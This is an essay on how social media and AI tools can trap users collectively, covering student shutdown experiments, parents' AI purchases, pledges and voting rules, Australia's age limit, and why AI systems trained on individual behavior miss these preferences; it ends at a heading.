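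The Maps result is the most awkward. The app's value fell by $32 between the first step and the third, although a navigation app should not make life much worse for people who don't have it. If the method alone lowered the social media values by the same $32, correcting for it would raise the average for TikTok from −$24 to +$8 and the average for Instagram from −$6 to +$26.

That is the harshest correction, and it probably goes too far. Some people may dislike seeing others absorbed in any app, in which case part of the $32 is an ordinary externality. Others may dislike large technology companies. The researchers' own comparison is more cautious than their headline. Value fell by $21 more for Instagram than for Maps, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. So social media does have something that navigation apps lack, but the size of the trap depends on how one explains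 the fall for Maps.

Unpaid answers also cast some doubt on the paid ones. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of respondents would rather live in a world without Maps, whereas 26 percent of its users chose to switch it off for everyone on campus. One reason may be that the choice behind the 26 percent, like those behind the 60 and 46 percent for social media, had no money on either side. Students who regretted the shutdown could end it by logging back in, so they had little to lose and might have chosen it out of curiosity. The dollar amounts are less open to this objection because they come from choices in which students had to turn down money.

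Among TikTok users, 33 percent said they would prefer a world without the app, while 60 percent chose the campus shutdown. Among Instagram users, 57 percent said they would prefer a world without the app, and 46 percent chose the shutdown. A student can want a month's break shared with classmates without wanting a world in which the app never existed, or the reverse.

### Would the shutdown ever happen?

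The researchers never came close to recruiting two-thirds of the students at any university. Their final samples averaged three or four students from each of 365 universities, and no shutdown took place. The researchers had not lied to students, but they concede that the wording suggested a shutdown was likely and that this came close to deception. They saw no other practical way to make the choice count.

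On average, the Instagram users thought there was a 45 percent chance that the researchers would recruit enough students. Users whose estimates were above the median valued Instagram's existence at −$19, and those whose estimates were below it valued it at +$4. Bursztyn and colleagues take this as a sign that doubt made the results milder than they should have been. But people who strongly want a shutdown may also be more inclined to believe it will happen, in which case the pattern doesn't show how doubt affected the answers.

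Even a student who believed the shutdown could happen had little chance of deciding it. If the study recruited 7,000 students at a large university, each would have a 1 in 7,000 chance of being the chooser. With a 45 percent chance that the shutdown would go ahead and a one-in-two chance that the third step would count, a student's answer would have about 1 chance in 31,000 of mattering. Overstating one's dislike of TikTok by $100 would then cost a third of a cent on average. The answers could therefore be partly expressive, like votes in a large election. If expression added ten points to support for the shutdown, as it may have done in some of the voting experiments, then without it half of TikTok's users would still favor the shutdown, but only a little over a third of Instagram's would.

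### Who took part

Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the survey were willing to give their account name and take part in the deactivation study. Those who declined probably include the people who like the platforms most, although many gave privacy as a reason. Of the Instagram users who declined, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent of all Instagram users who began the survey.

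The researchers then dropped people who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with the price their own choices implied. Keeping everyone in makes little difference, and the average value of a shutdown becomes −$21 for TikTok and −$7 for Instagram. The samples have a higher share of women than the platforms' student users do, and nobody knows how teenagers or older adults would answer.

Students could state negative values only in the third step, which alone could have made that step look worse. To test this, the researchers assumed that everyone who would quit alone for nothing had the lowest possible value, −$210. Even then, the average price for quitting alone was positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. The researchers also checked whether the first offer influenced people's final price. It had no clear effect in the first step, but in the second, a first offer that was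 $20 higher raised TikTok users' price by about $9. The true drop in value when others leave may therefore be larger than 29 percent.

The price of quitting alone, by contrast, is probably somewhat higher than what the platform itself is worth to users, because it includes the bother of sending in screenshots and letting strangers look at their profiles.

### Are the students trapped by each other?

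People may also want a platform gone because they can't stop scrolling, regardless of what other users do. The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Among these Instagram users, 76 percent mentioned a fear of missing out and 11 percent mentioned addiction. Among the TikTok users, 40 percent mentioned a fear of missing out and 33 percent mentioned addiction. Their continued use of TikTok therefore seems to be partly a problem of willpower.

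In the TikTok survey, 33 percent of participants ranked "only I deactivate" above both everyone deactivating and nobody deactivating. Anyone can deactivate their own account in a minute. The question was hypothetical and set no time limit, but some of these people probably wanted to quit and couldn't. A shutdown would help them in the same way that a pub's smoking ban helps a smoker who wants to quit.

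The researchers also asked users how they would feel if they alone left Instagram. Of those who would prefer a world without it, 38 percent mentioned missing out, but 35 percent expected not to mind and 18 percent expected to benefit. This fits poorly with the $53 that the average user would supposedly lose by being left out. Perhaps people describe their discomfort poorly, or perhaps the prices include things other than exclusion, such as boredom.

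Another objection is that students may be stuck on a poor platform and want everyone to move to a better one, without necessarily wanting less social media. Bursztyn and colleagues answer that nearly all their participants already had accounts on several platforms, and that people who leave one mostly spend the time on something other than social media. A later experiment by an overlapping team gives the objection some support. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed American ban on TikTok, under which all users would leave at once, with a single user's departure. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, so a joint exit may be attractive partly because one's friends move to other apps.

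There is little independent confirmation. The closest tests come from members of the same group, and the campus experiment would be harder to repeat because anyone who looks it up can learn that no shutdown followed. Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical paper, *Bad Networks*, which Donaldson summarizes. In their model, a few "instigators" who gain status from a network join early, and "resistors" who dislike it follow once staying away becomes worse for them. The model shows that traps can form easily among people who make no mistakes. The paper adds no new measurements, and it cites the student experiment as evidence that users want to leave.

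Even with the harsher corrections, a sizable share of these students would turn down money to have a month in which nobody used a platform they use themselves. The figures are too uncertain to show that TikTok or Instagram does more harm than good overall.

The researchers also tested the idea on other goods in an unpaid survey of 500 Americans. Of those who owned a luxury brand, 44 percent would prefer a world without it, and 91 percent of iPhone owners would rather Apple released a new model every other year than every year. Respondents had no money at stake in their answers, and some may want fewer iPhone models simply because yearly releases seem wasteful.

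### Parents and AI tools

Three of the four economists later joined two others to study parents who pay for AI tools. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports two main experiments with 1,992 parents of 13- to 18-year-olds. Most of the parents said their teenager had already used AI. The figures below come from the first experiment, with 993 American parents.

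Each parent stated the most they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their teenager's schoolwork. The model was Claude Pro, without restrictions designed for learners. The pricing method was the same as for the students, except that parents were buying rather than selling. The computer drew a sum of money at random. Parents who had stated a higher amount received the subscription, and the others received the money. A parent who valued the subscription at $25 but said $50 might therefore get it instead of $40 in cash, and lose $15.

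Parents named their price four times, assuming in turn that 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the other teenagers in their state used AI tools. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points added to that share, or about $11 from the lowest share to the highest, an increase of more than 60 percent.

The payments support this result less than they seem to. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, an earlier version of the paper, that one parent in 100 received a prize, and that only the price for the share of teenage AI users closest to the true share counted. Since about 93 percent of the parents' own teenagers had used AI tools, the price for a 20 percent share was unlikely to count. Parents nonetheless said they thought each share quite likely. Half of the people who started the survey failed the question about how the pricing worked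 and could not continue, so the results describe people who understand such schemes.

Parents who see four rising percentages on one screen may feel that their prices should rise too. To check this, the researchers showed each of 186 other parents only the lowest or the highest percentage. Those who read 20 percent named $17.98 on average, and those who read 80 percent named $26.02. This is a clear increase of about 45 percent, though smaller than in the main experiment.

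### A warning that changed one answer and not the other

Before naming their prices, all the parents in the first experiment read that AI improves students' performance in writing and language tasks while they are using it. A random half also read about an experiment in which high school students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 percent lower on a test of quantitative reasoning when they had to work without it. Reading about this experiment made parents clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on children's skills but barely changed what they would pay.

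Parents then said whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools and that all learn as they did before. Among parents who had not read the warning, 44 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of those who had.

The researchers interpret this as a rat race. A parent who expects AI to harm children's skills still buys it so that their child won't fall behind classmates who have it, but would welcome a rule that took it away from all the children. In the terms of the student experiment, the warning lowered product market surplus but left individual consumer surplus unchanged.

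But the researchers used money only to measure individual consumer surplus. A parent's price at a given level of use is *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*), and it can rise with *X* for two reasons. Being without AI may become worse as other children get it, or having it may become better, for example because teachers set homework that suits it. Only the first reason could contribute to a trap. The prices don't show which reason applies, so the argument for a trap depends on the question about a world without AI, which was hypothetical.

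This weakens the result, because parents gave up nothing by saying yes, and some of them may not accept such a rule if they had to give something up. The 57 percent is therefore not comparable with the 60 percent of TikTok users, who believed that their choice might take effect, and we can't tell how many dollars a school without AI is worth to these parents. The contrast between the two effects of the warning is also weaker evidence than it looks. Parents who have just read about harm can easily express concern when their answer has no consequences, but they have a reason to think harder when it might decide what they receive. If most of the concern were just talk, we would expect the warning to change only the answers without consequences.

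The question also combined a ban with a return to older ways of teaching, and it didn't mention the parent's own school. ECONtribute's press release *AI for homework* (2026) describes the change from 44 to 57 percent as growing support for school-wide rules or bans. A parent could want limits at school and still think banning AI for every student goes too far.

Random assignment does at least establish that the warning caused the 13-point rise, whatever the answers are worth. Other results in the paper also count against the view that the answers were only talk:

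- If parents took other families' use as a sign that AI is good, they would pay more when use is high and be less keen on a ban. In two further experiments, telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not reduce support for a ban.
- A stronger warning, which added a policy report's conclusion that the risks of AI in education may outweigh its benefits, did lower what parents would pay. Their prices still rose with other teenagers' use. So parents weren't deaf to evidence about harm, and the claim that warnings leave demand unchanged holds only for the milder one.
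- Support for a ban depended on the tool. In an experiment with 202 parents, 56 percent would ban an app that solves math problems for students, and 39 percent would ban one that tutors them, although other teenagers' use raised the price of both by similar amounts. People who were just voicing a general unease about AI would have been less likely to make this distinction.

When the researchers asked parents who favored a ban why they still let their teenager use AI, the most common reason was fear of falling behind, but only about 20 percent mentioned it. In a separate survey of about 200 parents, most said they would not allow their child to use AI if the child's peers didn't use it. If those answers are accurate, the situation is an assurance game, which an agreement among the families in a class could settle. But parents would still pay about $18 for the subscription when only 20 percent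 of teenagers used AI, so they would have had a reason to break such an agreement, unless they care more about keeping their word than about the child's next test.

Researchers could, in principle, ask the missing question with real money. They could offer the parents of one class a month without AI for all their children, let one randomly chosen parent decide for the class, and find out how much money that parent would turn down to get it. Compliance would be even harder to verify than in the campus shutdown, because researchers can see whether a student has deactivated an account but not whether a teenager uses a chatbot at home.

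## Choosing a rule that people will keep

Parents who want no child in a class to use AI for homework could sign a pledge, vote to penalize families that break it, or ask the school for a ban. Which will work depends largely on whether parents would still be tempted to break the rule once the others had joined.

### Pledges that depend on other signatures

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign, asks parents to promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade. The promise takes effect once ten families in the child's grade have made it, so no parent has to go first.

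A pledge that takes effect only when enough people sign suits an assurance game. Suppose the smoky town offers shared heating, which gets cheaper as more households join, and a pledge to give up stoves takes effect at 80,000 signatures. If the pledge fails, signers lose nothing. If it succeeds, a household that signed gets about 840, compared with 800 for one that stayed out and kept its stove. Signing therefore never leaves a household worse off than not signing, and the town needs no inspectors afterwards because nobody who joined wants to go back.

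With ordinary heating, the town is in a prisoner's dilemma, so a household that expects the same pledge to succeed does better by not signing. Requiring all 100,000 signatures removes that incentive but lets any one household block the pledge. The pledge must also be an enforceable contract, since every signer would still gain 199.99 by lighting the stove again. Pledges of money are easier to enforce than pledges of conduct, because an organizer can collect the money in advance and return it if the target isn't met.

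Pessimism can also sink a pledge, since people who expect it to fail have no reason to sign. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). If the pledge fails, the organizer pays a bonus to everyone who signed. With a bonus of 5 and ordinary heating, a household in the town faces these results:

| Signatures required | What the other households do | Sign | Don't sign |
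|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | At least one refuses | 5 | 0 |
| 100,000 | All sign | 800 | 0 |
| 80,000 | Fewer than 79,999 sign | 5 | 0 |
| 80,000 | Exactly 79,999 sign | 600 | 0 |
| 80,000 | 80,000 sign | 600.01 | 800 |

When the pledge needs every signature, each household does better by signing, whatever the others do. If everyone sees this, the pledge succeeds and the organizer never pays a bonus. But if one household refuses, the organizer owes the other 99,999 about 500,000 in total. When the pledge needs only 80,000 signatures, the bonus keeps households from all refusing because they expect the pledge to fail, but a household sure of success still prefers not to sign. Tabarrok's contract therefore works best in small groups whose members all value the result at more than their share of the cost. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas (2021) found in laboratory crowdfunding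 that bonuses for early pledges helped more projects reach their targets, though these projects asked people for money rather than a lasting change in behavior.

### Groups that choose penalties

A rule needs penalties where people would be tempted to cheat, and experimenters have tested whether people will choose penalties that could be used against them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants play a public goods game for 30 rounds. Before each round, every participant chose between a community where members only made contributions and one where they could then pay to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

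At first, only about a third of participants chose the community with punishment. Its members punished people who gave little, and contributions rose almost to the maximum, while contributions in the other community collapsed. By the end, more than nine in ten participants had moved to the community with punishment. People's initial dislike of penalties poorly predicted what they chose after seeing both systems. Opinion in Stockholm changed in a similar way once drivers had lived with the congestion charge.

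Penalties don't always help. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with punishment in 16 participant pools around the world. In some places, many people punished those who gave more than they did, and punishment raised cooperation much less there. A group should know whom its members are likely to punish before it lets them punish each other.

Participants in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment could join a community whose rules already existed. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl had groups of four decide whether to create an organization that would penalize any member who did not contribute everything. Each player first chose whether to join, and the organization was set up only if everyone who joined voted for it. Players who stayed out faced no penalty and still benefited from what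 the members contributed.

One version used the same payoffs as the Zurich public goods game. Three members who went ahead without the fourth would gain 4 tokens each, before the small cost of running the organization, and the outsider would gain 24. Players who cared only about their own earnings would accept this, but members often voted the organization down, giving up their own gain rather than letting one person profit from their restraint. Most of the organizations that did go ahead included everyone. A rule with exemptions may therefore fail to win support even when it would leave everyone it binds better off.

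### Does it matter who chose the rule?

Groups that vote for a rule usually follow it better than groups that have it imposed on them, but this could be because cooperative people vote for such rules. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) separated this explanation from the effect of voting itself. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 50 if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player earned 10. Groups of four then voted on a fine that would cut a lone defector's earnings to 48.

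A computer randomly decided whether to honor the vote and, if not, whether to impose the fine. The researchers could therefore compare people who had voted for the fine and got it, according to whether their group or the computer had imposed it. The fine increased cooperation in both cases, but the effect was about 40 percent greater when the group had chosen it.

The fine turned the game into an assurance game. Cooperating earned more than defecting only if the other player was more than about 94 percent likely to cooperate, so players needed a lot of confidence in each other. A vote that counts provides some, because it shows members that others in their group want cooperation. Tyran and the economist Lars Feld (2006) found a similar effect with fines too small to make free riding unprofitable. Imposing such a fine did not achieve compliance, but groups that had voted for it contributed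 much more, and their members expected each other to contribute more. It is hard to tell whether these expectations explain the whole effect or whether people also feel a duty to keep a rule they chose.

### Letting the middle vote decide

Some rules set how much people may take from a shared resource rather than forbidding its use. A few greedy people can ruin such a resource even when most people use it with restraint. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing.

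Without a rule, the groups almost always exhausted the pool eventually, although most people took 10 or less. In a second version, each person proposed an amount and all five received the median proposal. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool.

Suppose four people propose 10 and one proposes 20. The average is 12, which would exhaust the pool, but the median is 10. The greedy member can't raise the median by proposing more, so nobody gains by exaggerating. If a third of the population would take 20 and everyone else 10, a random group of five would preserve the pool about 13 percent of the time when people choose freely and about 79 percent of the time with a median vote, because then only three of the five have to propose 10.

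Voting also reassured conditional cooperators, who might otherwise have taken more because they expected others to. But voting worked only when the result bound everyone. When it bound three people and left two free to take what they liked, the pools did not last. If two people take 20 each, the other three must share 10 or less for the pool to survive.

### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to prevent anyone under 16 from holding an account. A platform that failed to do so initially risked a penalty of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Children and parents face no penalty.

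A law banning TikTok could close a collective action gap. The college students whom Bursztyn and colleagues studied would on average have paid to have everyone leave TikTok, but they wanted money to leave by themselves. Bursztyn and Sunstein point out that this looks like a strong argument for a ban, since a law can make everyone leave at once.

Three studies measured what happened in the first few months of the limit. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the evaluation by the regulator, eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the limit began and about three months later. A study announced by BMJ Group also surveyed participants before and after, in this case 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17, concentrated in New South Wales. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), a University of Chicago working paper, surveyed 507 teenagers aged 14 to 18 in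 March and April 2026. It had no earlier survey, so it compared 14- and 15-year-olds with those aged 16 to 18, who are still allowed to hold accounts.

| Source | Who and what | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety Commissioner | Aged 10–15, had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| eSafety Commissioner | Aged 10–15, used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
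| BMJ Group | Aged 14–15, used social media daily | 78% | 69% |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Aged 14–15, used a restricted platform in the past week | 87.1% (those aged 16–18) | 63.8% |

The Chicago figure of about 27 percent compliance comes from the last row. If 87.1 percent of the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms and 63.8 percent did, about 27 percent of those potential users stayed away. Comparing with American 14- and 15-year-olds, 97.5 percent of whom used the platforms, raises the figure to 35 percent. The teenagers don't seem to have hidden their use, because a method that conceals each person's answer from the researchers found almost the same share of users, 64.5 percent.

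These studies measure slightly different things. The law restricts accounts, not viewing, so a child who watches YouTube without logging in breaks no rule but still counts as a user. In the regulator's sample, the share of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, while the share using the platforms fell by only about a twentieth. The BMJ study found that more than 85 percent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, much higher than the Chicago figure. All three studies rely on young people's self-reports, and all three found that most of the intended change hadn't happened.

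### Weak checks and the pull of friends

The regulator blames the platforms, which would mean that Australia had barely tried the rule. Among children who still had an account, 50.2 percent said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 percent had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and only 7.4 percent had used a VPN, which hides a user's location. *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* (2026), by the regulator's academic partner, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, also treats the missing age checks as the main finding.

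Bursztyn and colleagues put more weight on friends. Of the teenagers still using social media, 42 percent said their friends were still there and 27 percent mentioned a fear of missing out. Both accounts can be right, because weak checks left teenagers free to stay or leave, and their friends gave them a reason to stay.

The researchers asked another 328 teenagers what share of their peers were complying and what share would have to comply before they did so themselves. The banned 14- and 15-year-olds thought on average that 30 percent were complying, close to the estimated 27 percent, and said 68 percent would have to comply before they did. Misjudging how many of their peers complied therefore doesn't explain why so few did, and telling them the true figure would have corrected little. The survey didn't ask whether they misjudged how many of their peers *approved* of the limit.

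The researchers then compared each possible level of compliance with the share of teenagers who said that level would be enough for them to comply. Fewer than 27 percent said the existing level of 27 percent would be enough, so compliance could not stay there. Of the teenagers who were complying, 42 percent would stop if only a third of their peers complied, leaving about 15 percent of the whole group. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study puts the level that could sustain itself at 18 percent.

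The answers don't suggest that compliance would sustain itself once it passed two-thirds. At nearly every level of compliance, the share of teenagers willing to comply was too small to maintain that level, so even if platforms removed most underage users, some would return. Similarly, some players in public goods games give only 80 percent of what they expect others to give. Platforms would have to keep checking ages unless teenagers' preferences changed.

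The answers are hypothetical, though, and the compliers' answers don't fully match their behavior. They said they needed 60 percent of their peers to comply and believed that 45 percent did, yet they were complying. Some may have had their accounts deleted or had strict parents, and others may have overstated what they needed.

A follow-up in June supported the pessimistic prediction. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the paper, reports that compliance fell from about 25 percent to about 5 percent in two months. Max Planck Society's *Social media* (2026) gives figures of 27 and 6 percent, and adds that the share of 14- and 15-year-olds using a restricted platform rose from 64 to 92 percent. Half of the teenagers said they had left at least one platform but returned when they realized that most others were still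 using it.

The drop in compliance may be smaller than it looks. If the researchers calculated compliance as they had in April, 92 percent use and 6 percent compliance imply that about 98 percent of the comparison group used the platforms, up from 87 percent. The limit never covered those teenagers, so its collapse can't explain the increase, and some of the change may reflect who answered the second survey. But compliance also collapsed among the 93 teenagers who answered both surveys, so differences in who answered are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

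### Being seen to comply

A league rule requiring helmets lets hockey players wear them without looking timid, but Australian teenagers who stay off social media have no similar excuse. In the Chicago survey, 44 percent said that those who comply are less popular than those who don't, and only 5 percent said they are more popular. Only 22 percent of the banned teenagers thought that breaking the limit had any consequences for the individual, so staying off looks like a personal choice.

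School classes make this harder by mixing ages. Fourteen-year-olds said that about 1 in 10 of their classmates was 16 or older, while 15-year-olds said that nearly 4 in 10 were. Among the 14-year-olds, 57 percent used the platforms, compared with 68 percent of the 15-year-olds. Older classmates may not be the cause of this difference, because older teenagers use social media more anyway. Bursztyn and colleagues still suggest setting the limit by school grade, so that the same rule applies to a whole class. This would also avoid the problem that Hauser's groups had when the vote did not bind two of the five members.

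The regulator did find that people's sense of what is normal had shifted somewhat. The share of children who said that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 percent, and the share who thought that those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. These answers were collected in March and April, before the follow-up that found compliance collapsing. News coverage of the limit may have shaped them as much as what children saw their friends do.

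### Whose rule is it?

Many of the people bound by Australia's social media age limit did not want it. Dudley-Nicholson's *More young people like social media ban than oppose it* describes a survey of 1,077 Australians aged 12 to 24 by the education company Year13. Overall, 47 percent supported the limit and 31 percent opposed it, but just over half of those aged 12 to 15 were opposed. The older respondents who approved were endorsing a rule that did not apply to them. Unlike Hauser's voters, who restrained themselves to benefit later groups that had no vote, Australian adults elected a parliament that restrained children, who could not vote.

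The limit is therefore a poor test of whether people keep rules they choose for themselves. Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment suggests that compliance with an imposed rule would be weaker, but no comparison group of Australian teenagers voted for the same limit, so nobody can say how much the lack of consent mattered. Adults often have good reasons to overrule children, as they do with seat belts, but a rule made that way can't rely on the willingness that a vote might create, so it needs more enforcement.

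Parents who support the limit come closer to binding themselves. About 68 percent of parents in the regulator's evaluation supported the limit both before it began and three months later. A common rule can solve the problem of a parent who wants to refuse a child an account but fears leaving the child out. But of the children who still had accounts, 10.9 percent said a parent had helped them past a platform's age restriction. The published results don't show whether any of those parents also supported the limit, so they can't establish whether there is a collective action gap among parents.

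Teenagers might consent more readily to a time limit than to a ban. In the Chicago survey, 72 percent of under-16s preferred an app that limits their time on social media over an outright ban. A class could set the limit by median vote, in which each student proposes a number of minutes a day and the middle proposal applies to everyone. Nobody has tried this with social media, and the class would need a way to check that students kept to the limit, but they would at least be bound by a rule they had a say in.

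Australia has chosen to enforce its existing rule more strictly. The Next Web's *Most Australian teens are still on social media* (2026) reports that the government doubled the maximum penalties in June and that the regulator is investigating Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Google and Reddit. According to Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* (2026), Parliament passed tougher enforcement laws in September. If platforms start checking ages properly, later surveys can show whether teenagers stay away once most of their friends have left or keep looking for ways back. The regulator plans to ask children whether they support the limit, which its first two surveys did not do.

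## What an AI system cannot learn from individual behavior

By June 2026, 92 percent of the Australian 14- and 15-year-olds in the follow-up survey were using a platform that the law was meant to keep them off. An AI system that inferred teenagers' preferences from their behavior would conclude that nearly all of them want to use these platforms. Each of them may want to, given that their friends do. But no amount of observing their behavior would show the system how many would prefer that nobody their age had an account.

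### How systems learn from what people do

A recommender system, the software that chooses what a feed shows next, predicts how a person will respond to each item and ranks the items by those predictions. As of April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of response, such as retweeting a post, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

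Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions. The function scores outcomes in a way that would make those actions sensible. Brian Ziebart and colleagues (2008) applied this method to GPS records of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn which routes drivers prefer. If drivers regularly go three minutes out of their way to avoid a steep hill, the method estimates that they dislike the hill at least as much as three extra minutes of driving.

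Companies train language models partly on people's ratings. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these picks, and the company trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Some companies also use ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in their products.

A click, a route and a rating all compare options open to one person while everyone else carries on as before.

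### Two people who behave alike

Two people, A and B, live in a world where almost everyone uses a certain platform. The value of a world without the platform is set at 0 for everyone.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the platform | 5 | −5 |
| Doesn't use it, though others do | 0 | −10 |
| Margin in favor of using it | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody uses it | 0 | 0 |

Both use the platform, both would stop if it cost more than 5, and both would have to be paid at least 5 to leave. But the platform makes A better off by 5 and B worse off by 5, so B is in a product market trap.

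Watching people for longer, or under more varied conditions, does not help. Suppose all these values grow in proportion to the share of other people on the platform, and an observer can see what each person would pay at every share.

| Share of others who use it | A uses it | A doesn't | B uses it | B doesn't | Margin for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
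| 100% | 5 | 0 | −5 | −10 | 5 |

The margins are the same in every row, so A and B make the same choice at every price. More generally, adding the same amount to a person's values for using and not using the platform doesn't change their choice, even if that amount depends on what others do. The person decides only whether to use the platform, so the added amount cancels out. Here, subtracting 10 times the share of other users from both of A's values gives B's values. An observer can measure the margin at every level of use, and even discover that it widens as more people join, but can't measure what other people's use adds to or takes from both options. In the terms of the student experiment, individual choices reveal individual consumer surplus but not product market surplus.

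The usual way of training on ratings has the same gap. A reward model's prediction of which answer someone will prefer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a request doesn't change any of its predictions. A student's ratings can show which of two AI-written essays the student likes better, but not whether the student would rather go to a school where no students had their essays written for them.

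### Mosquito nets in Kenya

Bursztyn and colleagues point to *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions* (Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya, 2022), which proves the result for market data. The paper uses purchases of mosquito nets in eleven Kenyan villages, where an earlier experiment had offered households nets at randomly varied prices.

In the model, the value of buying a net changes by α₁ as the share of buyers in the village goes from none to all, and the value of not buying changes by α₀. A household's choice depends on the difference between the two values, so purchases reveal only α₁ − α₀, not α₁ or α₀ separately. A household could become more likely to buy a net as its neighbors do because it likes to fit in, has heard from them that nets work, or believes that mosquitoes turned away by their nets will come to an unprotected house instead.

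Suppose α₁ − α₀ is 10 and a subsidy raises the share of households that buy from 20 to 60 percent. The neighbors' added purchases then raise each household's payoff from buying, relative to not buying, by 4. Sales are the same whether this is entirely a gain to buyers or entirely a loss to non-buyers. In the first case, a household that would have bought anyway is 4 better off, and one that still doesn't buy loses nothing. In the second, the buyer gains nothing and the non-buyer is 4 worse off. In a village of 100 households, where 20 buy with or without the subsidy and 40 never buy, the total effect on those 60 is a gain of 80 in the first case and a loss of 160 in the second.

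Bhattacharya and colleagues could predict from the Kenyan data how many households would buy under various subsidies, but their estimates of the overall effect on welfare ranged from a gain to a loss. So a system that predicts behavior accurately may still be unable to judge whether people are better off. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest asking people why they made their choices.

### When the missing amount matters

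An assistant that only has to help A or B decide whether to join the platform needs no more information. Joining leaves each of them 5 better off than staying out, so the same advice is right for both.

The missing amount matters when someone uses the data to make decisions for many people, such as setting a ranking rule, recommending a law or judging whether a product has been good for its users. It also matters when one system advises so many people that its advice changes what everyone does. If all 100,000 households in the smoky town ask the same assistant about their stoves, and it tells each one what is best for that household alone, the town will stay smoky.

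Optimizing for use can also increase the hidden loss, since a company can raise demand by making it worse to stay off its platform. An automated system can do this without anyone intending it, because one told to keep any change that makes people keener to use the platform will also keep changes that only make staying off worse. Bursztyn and colleagues think their findings most strongly support regulating features of this kind, such as those that deepen the divide between people with accounts and people without.

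### Votes are behavior too

Voting, signing a petition and leaving a platform together are also behavior, and they can reveal what clicks do not. In a secret vote on abolishing the platform, B would vote yes and A would vote no, because the ballot offers a choice between everyone using it and nobody using it. Choosing between a school that bans phones and one that allows them is similar, although the schools will differ in other ways.

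Individual choices can also be informative in small groups. If ten households share a courtyard and each expects the others to copy what it does, a household's decision about its own stove is partly a decision about the other nine, so the others' smoke no longer cancels out when it compares its options. The argument therefore applies only to choices people make while taking everyone else's conduct as given.

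Most of the data that AI systems learn from is about individual behavior. A platform may record thousands of a user's clicks but never ask them to vote on whether it should exist. Adding a few votes to the data would not be enough if the system treated votes and clicks as evidence of the same preference. Many inverse reinforcement learning methods treat an action that doesn't fit the rest as a mistake, so they could interpret a user's single vote against the platform as an error by someone who seems to like it.

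### Filling the gap with assumptions

A designer could assume what the data can't show. One option is the usual one of setting the value of not buying a product to zero, which Bhattacharya and colleagues point out is harmless only when that value doesn't depend on what others buy. They also discuss two other assumptions that would settle the matter. Applied to the platform, the three give these results at full use:

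| Assumption about other people's use | Estimated value to A | Estimated value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Helps users and doesn't affect non-users | 5 | 5 |
| Helps users and hurts non-users by the same amount | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hurts non-users and doesn't affect users | 0 | 0 |
| True value | 5 | −5 |

Any assumption that treats the same behavior in the same way must give A and B the same value. Under all three of these, other people's use never makes the platform worse for its users, so none of them gives −5. Bhattacharya and colleagues assume this too when they calculate the highest and lowest possible effects of a subsidy. The assumption is plausible for mosquito nets, since a neighbor's net doesn't spoil one's own, but less so for a platform where users compare themselves with each other.

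Inverse reinforcement learning has always needed assumptions beyond the observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell observed in 2000 that a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behavior, since someone who doesn't care what happens might do anything.

Developers also train language models on text in which people complain about platforms they use every day. This text is evidence of what people say rather than what they do. It could help a model guess that people like B exist, but it wouldn't show how common they are, because people who write complaints are not a random sample.

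### Mistaking impulse for preference

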